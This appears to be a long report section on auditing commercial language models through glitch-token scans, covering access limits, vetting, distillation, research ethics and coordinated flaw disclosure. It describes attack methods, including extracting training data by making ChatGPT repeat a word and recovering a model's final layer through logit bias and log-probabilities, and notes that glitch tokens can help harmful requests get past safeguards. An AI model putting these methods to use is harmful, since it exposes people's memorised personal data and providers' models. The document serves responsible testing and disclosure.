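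Some of the agencies' advice could make this worse. They recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, but an auditor who opens an account for a single scan would show the same pattern. They also advise companies that suspect distillation to "subtly alter responses". An auditor flagged by mistake would then collect false data without any error message, and might report an altered copy as a glitch token. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic briefly used in Fable 5 created the same risk. A visible refusal would do less damage to an audit, because the auditor would know which results were missing.

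### The restrictions now in place

Anthropic, citing national security, doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, a policy it stated in February. The ban applies whatever the purpose, so a university lab in Beijing can't buy access to audit Claude. The September advisory also mentions American companies' regional restrictions.

Anthropic also announced in February that it had strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups. It said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited these routes. Students and small research groups would naturally use the same routes to get access.

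Both companies also reserve some security tools for customers they have vetted, Anthropic through its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber, which controls access to a product line called Daybreak. Under OpenAI's October 2026 rate card for large business customers, every Daybreak user needs approval, and Daybreak Red needs a separate approval. Daybreak Red costs three to four times as much per token as Daybreak Blue, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol.

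OpenAI has extended vetting beyond security. Its GPT-6 Rosalind Research model for the life sciences is open only to approved organisations, and approval for Rosalind Discovery, a related product, doesn't cover it. A version of GPT-6 Astra set up for legal work also requires approval. An auditor who wants to compare these products with the ordinary models may therefore need several approvals from OpenAI.

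#### The June restriction on two Anthropic models

The most drastic restriction came from the US government, which ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. The two run on the same model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

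The government cited national security. Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* that Anthropic believed the order was a response to researchers' claim to have found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

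If Anthropic was right about the cause, the episode gives auditors a reason not to publish. Researchers who report a weakness in a model's safeguards normally hope the company will fix it. They may hesitate if the report could instead lead the government to withdraw the model from everyone, and companies may become less willing to let outsiders test their models.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, is on general sale. Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it would work with the government to extend access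 to more partners in the United States and abroad.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. If a similar order were issued, a company with such controls could cut off only foreigners. That would cause less disruption overall, but foreign auditors would lose access while their American colleagues kept it.

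### What testers have lost

The June suspension is the best-documented example of an access restriction disrupting testing. Every customer lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, so anyone testing it through Anthropic had to stop, whatever their nationality or purpose.

Two days after the order, 54 security professionals, including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. They argued that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also find insecure code, so the order took a good tool from defenders without stopping attackers from finding such code. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks in future. The letter doesn't measure how much work the suspension prevented.

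The evidence on how filters and vetting affect everyday work is mostly individual complaints. Begeek's French-language article *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) collects the views of six security researchers. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and of limits that seemed to change almost daily, even inside the vetted programmes. He said this was driving serious researchers to models they could download, such as GLM. An anonymous researcher at a maker of smartphone components said that Anthropic's tools, when used outside its programme, became almost useless once they detected security work.

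GLM comes from Z.AI, one of the six companies in the US advisory. If Thompson is right, restrictions meant partly to hold back Chinese developers are driving new users to some of those developers. But Thompson gives no figures, and some researchers choose local models for other reasons. Paolo Stagno, technical chief of the security company CrowdFense, called vetted programmes infantilising, but Stagno's team still uses leading models for reverse engineering. The team prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities because it doesn't want details of an unpatched flaw to reach a cloud provider.

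Switching to an open-weight model also helps only researchers who use the model as a tool. A security researcher who needs help finding bugs in other people's software can use GLM instead of Claude, but an auditor who wants to know whether Claude mishandles a token, gives dangerous advice or favours a political party has to test Claude.

### Open access or vetted access

Supporters of open access with monitoring point out that the same request can serve attack and defence. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told Begeek that defenders may need to ask an AI to exploit a bug to confirm that the bug is real and worth fixing. If a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a filter will block many defenders, and a provider that vets its users can only guess who will behave well. Providers already record what their customers send, so they could let people in and punish the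 ones who cause harm, which is the approach Thompson favours.

Vetting is also open to the objection that Longpre and colleagues raised to researcher programmes, that the company under examination chooses its examiners.

Supporters of vetting reply that punishment comes too late for some harms. Closing a distiller's account doesn't recover the answers already collected. Anthropic argues that models trained on those answers are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that nobody can recall such a model once its developer has published the weights. The possible uses are also serious. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

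Vetting can also give a legitimate tester more access than it would have without vetting. A provider that knows who is calling and why can raise the account's limits, relax its filters and tell the abuse team not to close the account. For a large audit, one application may take less time than weeks of working around low limits and false alarms.

A provider could also require vetting only for dangerous tests and limit how much text an unvetted account can collect, rather than how many requests it can make. At five output tokens per reply, the V3 scan produces about 707,000 tokens. If replies in DeepSeek's alleged campaign averaged 1,000 tokens, the campaign produced about 150 million tokens, over 200 times as many from a similar number of calls.

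A monthly cap of 50 million output tokens would then allow most of the audits priced earlier. The V3 scan would use about 29 million with 200 reasoning tokens per reply, and 300 runs of a 50-step agent would use 7.5 million. But the cap would not stop small-scale distillation. The 5,000 answers that the Shanghai researchers selected would total only 10 million tokens at 2,000 tokens each, so any volume limit low enough to block that project would also block the larger audits.

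### Do volume limits stop determined misusers?

Anthropic's figures suggest that limits on individual accounts do little against a large, organised campaign, and the company reported that new accounts replaced the ones it banned. The campaigns it described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts), and the Alibaba figures give an average of about 1,160. Usage may have varied widely between accounts. An auditor who runs the V3 scan from one account makes over 120 times as many calls as the higher average. A cap low enough to restrict the average account in these campaigns would therefore make the scan impossible.

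A cap aimed at a single account would affect auditors similarly. To spread 150,000 exchanges over a year, a provider would have to allow no more than about 411 a day. At that rate, the V3 scan would take 344 days. The cap would not prevent misuse that takes only a few calls.

The best argument for volume limits is that they slow distillation campaigns down. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and a slower campaign would have given Anthropic longer to respond. Delay also makes the data less valuable. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that distillers badly want data from the newest model. Limits may also deter less organised misusers, who would not appear in a report about huge campaigns.

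Tight limits on each account probably slow small auditors more than they slow large distillers, judging by the published evidence. But that evidence covers only campaigns that went ahead despite the limits, so it can't show how many others the limits prevented, or how much larger the known campaigns would have been without limits.

Providers could answer much of this from their own records. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI sharply raised the GPT-5 limit on its lowest paid tier. If volume limits hold back distillation, suspected cases on that tier should then have risen more than on accounts whose limits stayed the same. If they did not, the old limit was probably slowing legitimate customers for little benefit.

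An experiment would show more clearly whether higher rate limits increase abuse. A provider could raise the limit for a random selection of accounts and compare their rate of confirmed abuse with that of accounts whose limit stayed the same. Abuse is rare, so both groups would have to be large. If 1 account in 1,000 normally turns out to be abusive, each group would need about 23,500 accounts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

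How much these restrictions hinder auditors also needs measuring. Providers could publish how many accounts they suspend for suspected distillation and how many they restore on appeal, with separate figures for researchers. They could also report how long applicants to vetted-access programmes wait and how many are rejected. Auditors could register large tests before starting and record whether they completed each one and, if not, whether price, a rate limit, a filter or a suspension stopped it. If higher limits led to more completed audits without increasing abuse, the case for keeping the lower limits as a safeguard would be weak. If abuse rose sharply, providers would have good reason to reserve the higher limits for vetted users.

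## Deciding whether to scan, and reporting what is found

A tester with money, access and a good legal position may still have reasons not to run a scan. The replies can contain strangers' phone numbers, the results can help attackers, and the provider may object. Researchers in computer security and internet measurement have faced similar choices for years, and some of their rules also apply to language models.

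### Does the provider have to agree?

A US working group adapted the principles of medical research ethics to research on computer systems. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, set out four:

- **Respect for persons:** People take part voluntarily and with informed consent. Researchers also respect people whom the work affects without being its target.
- **Beneficence:** Researchers avoid doing harm, and weigh the probable harms against the probable benefits.
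- **Justice:** Researchers share the burdens and benefits fairly.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** Researchers check the law, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

These principles cover any research that could harm people, even if it has no human subjects in the usual sense. A vocabulary scan has no such subjects, so a university ethics board may exempt it without looking closely. The working group warned that many boards lack the technical knowledge to spot the risks. A tester should therefore list the people affected: the provider and its other customers, anyone whose details are in the training data, anyone who reads the replies, and users who could be harmed if a fault is published.

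Informed consent exists to protect people who could suffer in an experiment, which a company can't, so the case for asking the provider's permission rests on other grounds. The provider owns the service, and the tester accepted its conditions when opening the account. Breaking that agreement needs a justification even if nobody gets hurt, whatever the legal risk. The provider may also know that a test would strain its servers or that a fault is already being repaired. Permission can improve the results too. OpenAI once agreed in advance to an attack on its own models, and then told the researchers whether their measurements were right.

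But if testers need a company's permission, the company can turn away its critics. People don't expect a consumer magazine to ask a carmaker before testing its brakes. A provider that knows about a test in advance can also fix only the faults the tester plans to look for. The public has a large stake in the results, too. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre points out that companies are deploying these systems to hundreds of millions of people at a time, while their means of finding and fixing flaws lag far behind those of the software industry.

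The argument for testing without the provider's consent is strong when the tester only measures how a product answers ordinary requests. It is weaker when a test could expose other people's data or produce a working attack, because then the risk falls on people who had no say. Asking first also takes little effort in those cases, and if the provider refuses, the tester can still try the method on an open-weight model.

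#### Does paying settle the matter?

Paying for access resolves part of the question of whether to scan a model. A provider that sells replies by the token has agreed to supply them, and the fee compensates it for the computing time. If the terms also allow research, as DeepSeek's did in January 2025, a tester who pays for 141,396 short replies has as much consent from the provider as any other customer.

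API fees go only to the provider. They don't help a person whose email address appears in a reply, or a user whom an attacker targets using a published fault. Paying the fees also doesn't permit a use that the terms exclude.

When a provider's terms forbid a test or leave its status unclear, the rules for waiving consent are a useful comparison. Under the US regulations that *The Menlo Report* describes, an ethics board can waive the consent of human subjects if the research involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and the researchers inform the subjects afterwards where appropriate. These conditions apply only by analogy, because a provider isn't a human subject. A scan that prompts a closed model to copy strings comes close to meeting all four, but a campaign to extract personal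 data fails the first because it involves more than minimal risk.

A scan should also benefit society rather than the researcher's reputation, so someone must be able to use the results. A first scan of a popular new model can help developers filter out bad tokens, but another list of misspellings from a model about to be retired probably helps nobody. Bit by Bit's *Respect for Law and Public Interest* suggests asking whether you would be comfortable reading about your procedures on the front page of your home-town newspaper.

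### What internet scanning can teach

Some security researchers send a probe to every public address on the internet, for example to count machines with a known weakness. They can't ask millions of owners for permission first. When Ullrich wrote *Researchers Scanning the Internet* (2025), he was tracking 36 groups that do this from about 33,000 addresses. He notes that some people consider any scan without permission unethical, while others accept scans that exploit no weakness and cause no damage.

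Even harmless scans create work. *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2025) points out that they add noise for administrators who are watching their networks for attacks. Three habits limit this nuisance. The first is keeping the load low. The developers of ZMap, a free scanning tool, advise users to scan at the slowest speed necessary, and more slowly still when they have fewer targets. The second is identifying the scan. Ullrich recommends RFC 9511, a technical document on how to attach a description and contact details to a probe. The third is letting network operators opt out of being scanned.

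Low load carries over well to language models. The other two need changes:

- **Identification:** A web server usually gives a stranger and a known researcher the same reply. A model provider could give a known auditor a different version, or take extra care with that account. Testers should open the account under their real name and answer questions honestly, but they don't have to announce which prompts belong to the test.
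- **Opt-out:** If one network leaves an internet survey, the survey loses a tiny part of its data. If OpenAI opts out of an audit of OpenAI's models, nothing remains. A tester should comply at once with a request to slow down or to avoid a specific harm. If the provider orders the whole test to stop, the tester should stop, but can still publish the finished part and report who ended it.

The comparison also fails in two broader ways. An API scan is less intrusive in one respect, because the provider offers the service and earns money from each call, whereas the owners of scanned machines never offered the scanner a service. But a language model can return pages of text about real people, while probes of machines mostly bring back short technical messages.

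### While the scan is running

#### Load

A vocabulary scan puts little load on a large provider. At 30 tokens a call, the DeepSeek-V3 scan would use about 4.2 million tokens, less than two runs of the 50-step agent described earlier would use. It would add 0.14 per cent to one day's traffic at a service that handles 100 million requests a day.

A small host, or a university running a model for its students, may have far less capacity, so the tester should ask about quiet hours and watch how long replies take. If replies slow down as the scan speeds up, other users are probably waiting too. But running more slowly than necessary makes it more likely that the model will change before the scan ends.

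#### Personal data

Models can repeat text they memorised in training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, checked 15,000 outputs from an attack on ChatGPT for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details. They searched for typical patterns, asked a language model to find more, and then looked up each candidate in a large collection of web text. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9 per cent of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8 per cent contained real personal information.

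That attack was designed to extract training data, so an ordinary scan should produce far less of it. The attack made the model repeat a word until it drifted into other text. It worked only with words that were single tokens, and some of these were over 100 times more effective than others. A scan could still extract training data by accident if a glitch token sends the model into a similar loop.

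The simplest protection is to cap the length of replies, since a five-token reply has little room for someone's address. Confirmation runs need longer replies, but a tester can screen these automatically before anyone reads them. An open-weight model on the tester's own computer is best for this, because sending the replies to another company would spread the data further.

*The Menlo Report* advises researchers to protect identifying records while they keep them, and to destroy them after a reasonable period for checking the results. This conflicts with publishing every raw reply so that others can rescore a scan. A reasonable compromise is to publish the replies with personal details replaced by labels, and to report how many the tester altered.

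#### People who read the replies

A model's vocabulary includes slurs and fragments of pornographic and gambling websites, and some faulty replies are worse than the tokens that caused them. In their attack on ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues found explicit content and material about guns and war, particularly when they asked the model to repeat a sexual word. Anyone hired to read such text should know this before accepting the job and be able to skip a batch without losing pay. Scripts can handle the obvious cases first and hide the remaining text until the reader chooses to view it.

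Keeping a copy of sexual images of children, whether real or generated, may be a crime, even if the copy is kept as evidence. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that few systems for reporting AI flaws give any guidance on this. A tester who comes across such material should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and contact the proper authority.

As for the model itself, Anthropic's 2026 ban on sustained, needless cruelty toward its models exempts research.

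#### Stopping rules

A tester who decides in advance when to stop is less likely to explain away a problem later. Reasonable rules for a vocabulary scan would be:

- **Pause** if more than 5 per cent of calls fail over ten minutes, or if replies become much slower.
- **Pause** if the screening program finds a real person's private details, until a change to the prompt or the length limit prevents it.
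- **Stop** if the provider asks, or if illegal material appears.
- **Stop and report** if a token opens the way to a serious attack. There is no need to collect 50 more examples first.

A pilot helps but can't replace these rules. If 1,000 random tokens produce no personal data, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent under the 3/*n* rule. In one pass over the 70,698 tokens of the DeepSeek scan, that would be about 212 replies containing personal data.

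The order of the tokens matters if a scan ends early. Byte-pair encoding creates common tokens first, so a script that follows the vocabulary's numbering tends to test common tokens before rare ones. If it stops halfway, it will probably have missed most of the glitch tokens. A script that shuffles the list first will have tested a random sample whenever it stops. If it finds 100 glitch tokens among the first 20,000, the tester can estimate that 0.5 per cent of the whole list are glitch tokens, give or take about 0.1 percentage points.

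### The 2023 extraction of training data

Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data. They estimated that they could recover around a gigabyte with a larger budget.

According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one of the researchers noticed ChatGPT behaving oddly on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. On 31 July the team realised that the strange text it produced matched web pages. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also sent early drafts to the makers of open models in the study.

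Waiting carried some risk, because other researchers came across the same behaviour in early August and discussed it publicly, although they didn't recognise the output as training data. The case also supports outside testing. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, according to OpenAI, yet as far as the team could tell, nobody had noticed how often it could reveal its training data.

OpenAI issued a patch, according to SC Media's *What can you get for $200?* The team had warned that blocking one prompt is much easier than fixing the underlying problem, which is that the model has memorised the text and can be made to repeat it. Later work supports the warning. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) developed two attacks that undo a model's chat training and recover thousands of training examples.

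In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of books from models made by four companies. They told all four companies in September 2025 and gave them 90 days to act. Three acknowledged the report, but the method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

### The 2024 recovery of model parameters

In the second study, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

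The method depends on a fact about matrices. A model turns its internal state, a list of *h* numbers, into one score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

*z* = *W* · *g*(*p*)

Here *g*(*p*) is the internal state after prompt *p*, *W* is the final layer, a table with *l* rows and *h* columns, and *z* is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the internal state. At most *h* of the lists can be independent, however many prompts an attacker sends, and the others are combinations of those. An attacker who collects enough lists and counts the independent ones learns *h*, the width of the model. The attacker can also use the same lists to recover *W*, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. The widths were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

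APIs don't return full lists of scores, but some returned log-probabilities and accepted a "logit bias", a setting that raises or lowers the score of a chosen token. By combining the two, the researchers could work out the full lists. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the width for under $200 and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes a more cautious approach than the 2023 team's. The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting any layer, confirmed the results with OpenAI, and then deleted the data. They published the widths of ada and babbage, which OpenAI had retired, but withheld the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request. They also warned services that weren't vulnerable to this attack, in case a variant worked against them.

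According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they sent their notices in December 2023, Google changed its API after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited customers' use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. This didn't block the attack, but Carlini and colleagues found it about ten times cheaper when they could combine the two. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

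The change also affected legitimate researchers, who use logit bias to steer a model's output. A scan like Waligóra's of GPT-4 would still have worked, because it needs only log-probabilities. But the features that reveal the most to an auditor also reveal the most to someone copying the model, so each new attack gives providers another reason to remove them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues have since shown, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, that 20 log-probabilities from a single call can reveal the number format a model uses for its scores.

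### How long to wait and what to withhold

All three teams used a 90-day delay before publication, a conventional compromise in software security. Publishing before a fix exists can help attackers more than users, because attackers often move faster. But a flaw that stays secret forever leaves users exposed to anyone who finds it independently. Carlini and colleagues, for example, exploited a weakness that another group discovered at about the same time.

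A 90-day wait suits language models less well than software. A provider can filter a single token within days, but removing memorised text may require a new model. The model also may not last 90 days. One version of DeepSeek-V3 held its API name for only a week. The tester has little reason to keep waiting if the flaw exists only in a model that the provider has withdrawn everywhere. But providers often keep an old model on the API after removing it from the app, so the tester should check.

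A tester can usually report that a fault exists without publishing the means to exploit it. The number of cases found, the model version and the general type of fault are enough for the public to judge its importance. The tester can publish the exact prompt and any personal data later or keep them private. To be able to prove later that the withheld results already existed, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

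Withholding a finding works best when it was hard to make. Anyone can repeat a vocabulary scan that costs a few dollars, so keeping the list of tokens it finds secret gives little protection. Withholding a prompt that combines several of those tokens into a reliable attack gives more protection, because finding the prompt took ideas as well as money.

### Coordinated disclosure

The two teams knew whom to contact, and several of their members worked at Google DeepMind. Other people may have only a general email address to write to. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West", with some people sharing jailbreaks on social media.

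Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed an alternative in March 2025, in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. As Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise it, the plan has three parts:

1. **A standard flaw report.** The tester fills in one form with the system, the times, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's replies, the form also gives how often the bad reply occurs.
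2. **Commitments from providers.** Companies publish rules for testers, promise not to sue those who follow them, and offer a reporting channel that accepts anonymous reports. They also pay for flaws outside security, such as safety problems.
3. **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** A central body receives reports, passes them to everyone who needs to act, sets a waiting period for sensitive flaws and then informs the public.

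The central body matters because a flaw in one model often exists in others. Under the proposal, one report could reach the developer, the companies hosting the model and the makers of apps built on it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to every report with the tag "Llama 3.3".

Glitch tokens would fit this system well, because developers of other models with the same tokenizer can use a list of those found in one model to choose which tokens to check in their own.

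*FLARE-AI*, a follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and the location, but most forms collect only the model's name of these details.

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduced a free tool that asks six required questions, with optional ones for more detail, and produces a report that computers can sort. They estimated that filling in a dozen separate forms could take a day or more, and said their demonstration version could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. A month later, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken.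 Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers. *FLARE-AI* avoids this by keeping no copies, so testers download their own report and choose who receives it. A coordination centre that tracks deadlines would need to keep records and protect them.

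### When a glitch-token list needs private notice

Most glitch tokens are embarrassing but not dangerous. If a model turns "everydaycalculation" into "percentcalc", users benefit from knowing at once, and an attacker gains almost nothing. How a token is reported should depend on what it does, regardless of whether it would earn a bounty.

| Effect of the token | Private notice first? | What to publish immediately |
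|---|---|---|
| The model misspells or replaces it | No, but send the provider a copy | The token, prompts and replies |
| The model writes endlessly or the call crashes | Yes, if someone could use it to run up bills or disrupt a service | The number of such tokens |
| The model ignores its safeguards, or an agent obeys a stranger | Yes | At most, the general type of fault |
| The model reveals personal data | Yes | Nothing that would help others retrieve the data |

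It can be hard to know which row applies. Tang and colleagues found that glitch tokens can help harmful requests get past a model's safeguards, so even an ordinary-looking list might contain something useful to an attacker. Checking would mean sending harmful requests, which the provider may forbid. A tester can instead run the check on an open-weight model with the same tokenizer, or send the provider the list and ask it to check. For an ordinary list, two weeks' notice would be a reasonable courtesy, and the tester need not wait longer if the provider doesn't reply.

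A tester who finds a fault in an open-weight model should tell the main hosting companies as well as the developer, because the developer can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded. If many companies are affected or nobody replies, the tester can report the fault to the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles software flaws involving several companies and accepts reports about any AI system.

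### What the report must record

Anyone repeating a scan needs much the same information as a developer fixing the fault it found. The table lists the minimum, with example entries for an invented scan of a model that costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Full dated name, plus the model name returned with each reply |
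| Dates | 3 December 2026, 09:00 to 10:40 UTC |
| Route | Developer's own API, one account, standard tier |
| Prompts and settings | Both prompts in full, temperature 0, five-token limit, reasoning off |
| Filter | 200,000 entries, of which 3,000 do not survive decoding and re-encoding |
| Repeats | One call per prompt, then ten for each flagged token |
| Results | 194,000 passed, 2,400 flagged, 700 confirmed |
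| Failures | 350 refusals and 250 tokens with no reply after five attempts |
| Check for missed faults | 3,000 random tokens from those that passed, ten calls each, none faulty |
| Cost | 448,000 calls, $2.24, plus 12 hours of reading |
| Disclosure | List sent to the provider on 4 December, two tokens withheld |

The reported outcomes should add up to the number of tokens sent, so that no token is unaccounted for. Here the passes, flags, refusals and missing replies total 197,000, which matches the number sent. The scan made 394,000 calls in the first pass, 24,000 for confirmation and 30,000 for the random check, or 448,000 in all. At 25 input and 5 output tokens each, the calls cost $2.24.

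Reporting the number of failures and repeats is more informative than a label such as "usually fails". A token that fails in nine of ten calls could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. For the worst tokens, another 40 calls would cost a fraction of a cent and narrow that range considerably.

The report should also include what went wrong, such as a crash that lost an hour of replies or a prompt the tester changed after seeing the first results. Testers should report scans that found nothing or never finished, too. The report can give the account's rate limits and how the script scheduled its calls, which would have helped explain the running time of Waligóra's GPT-4 scan.
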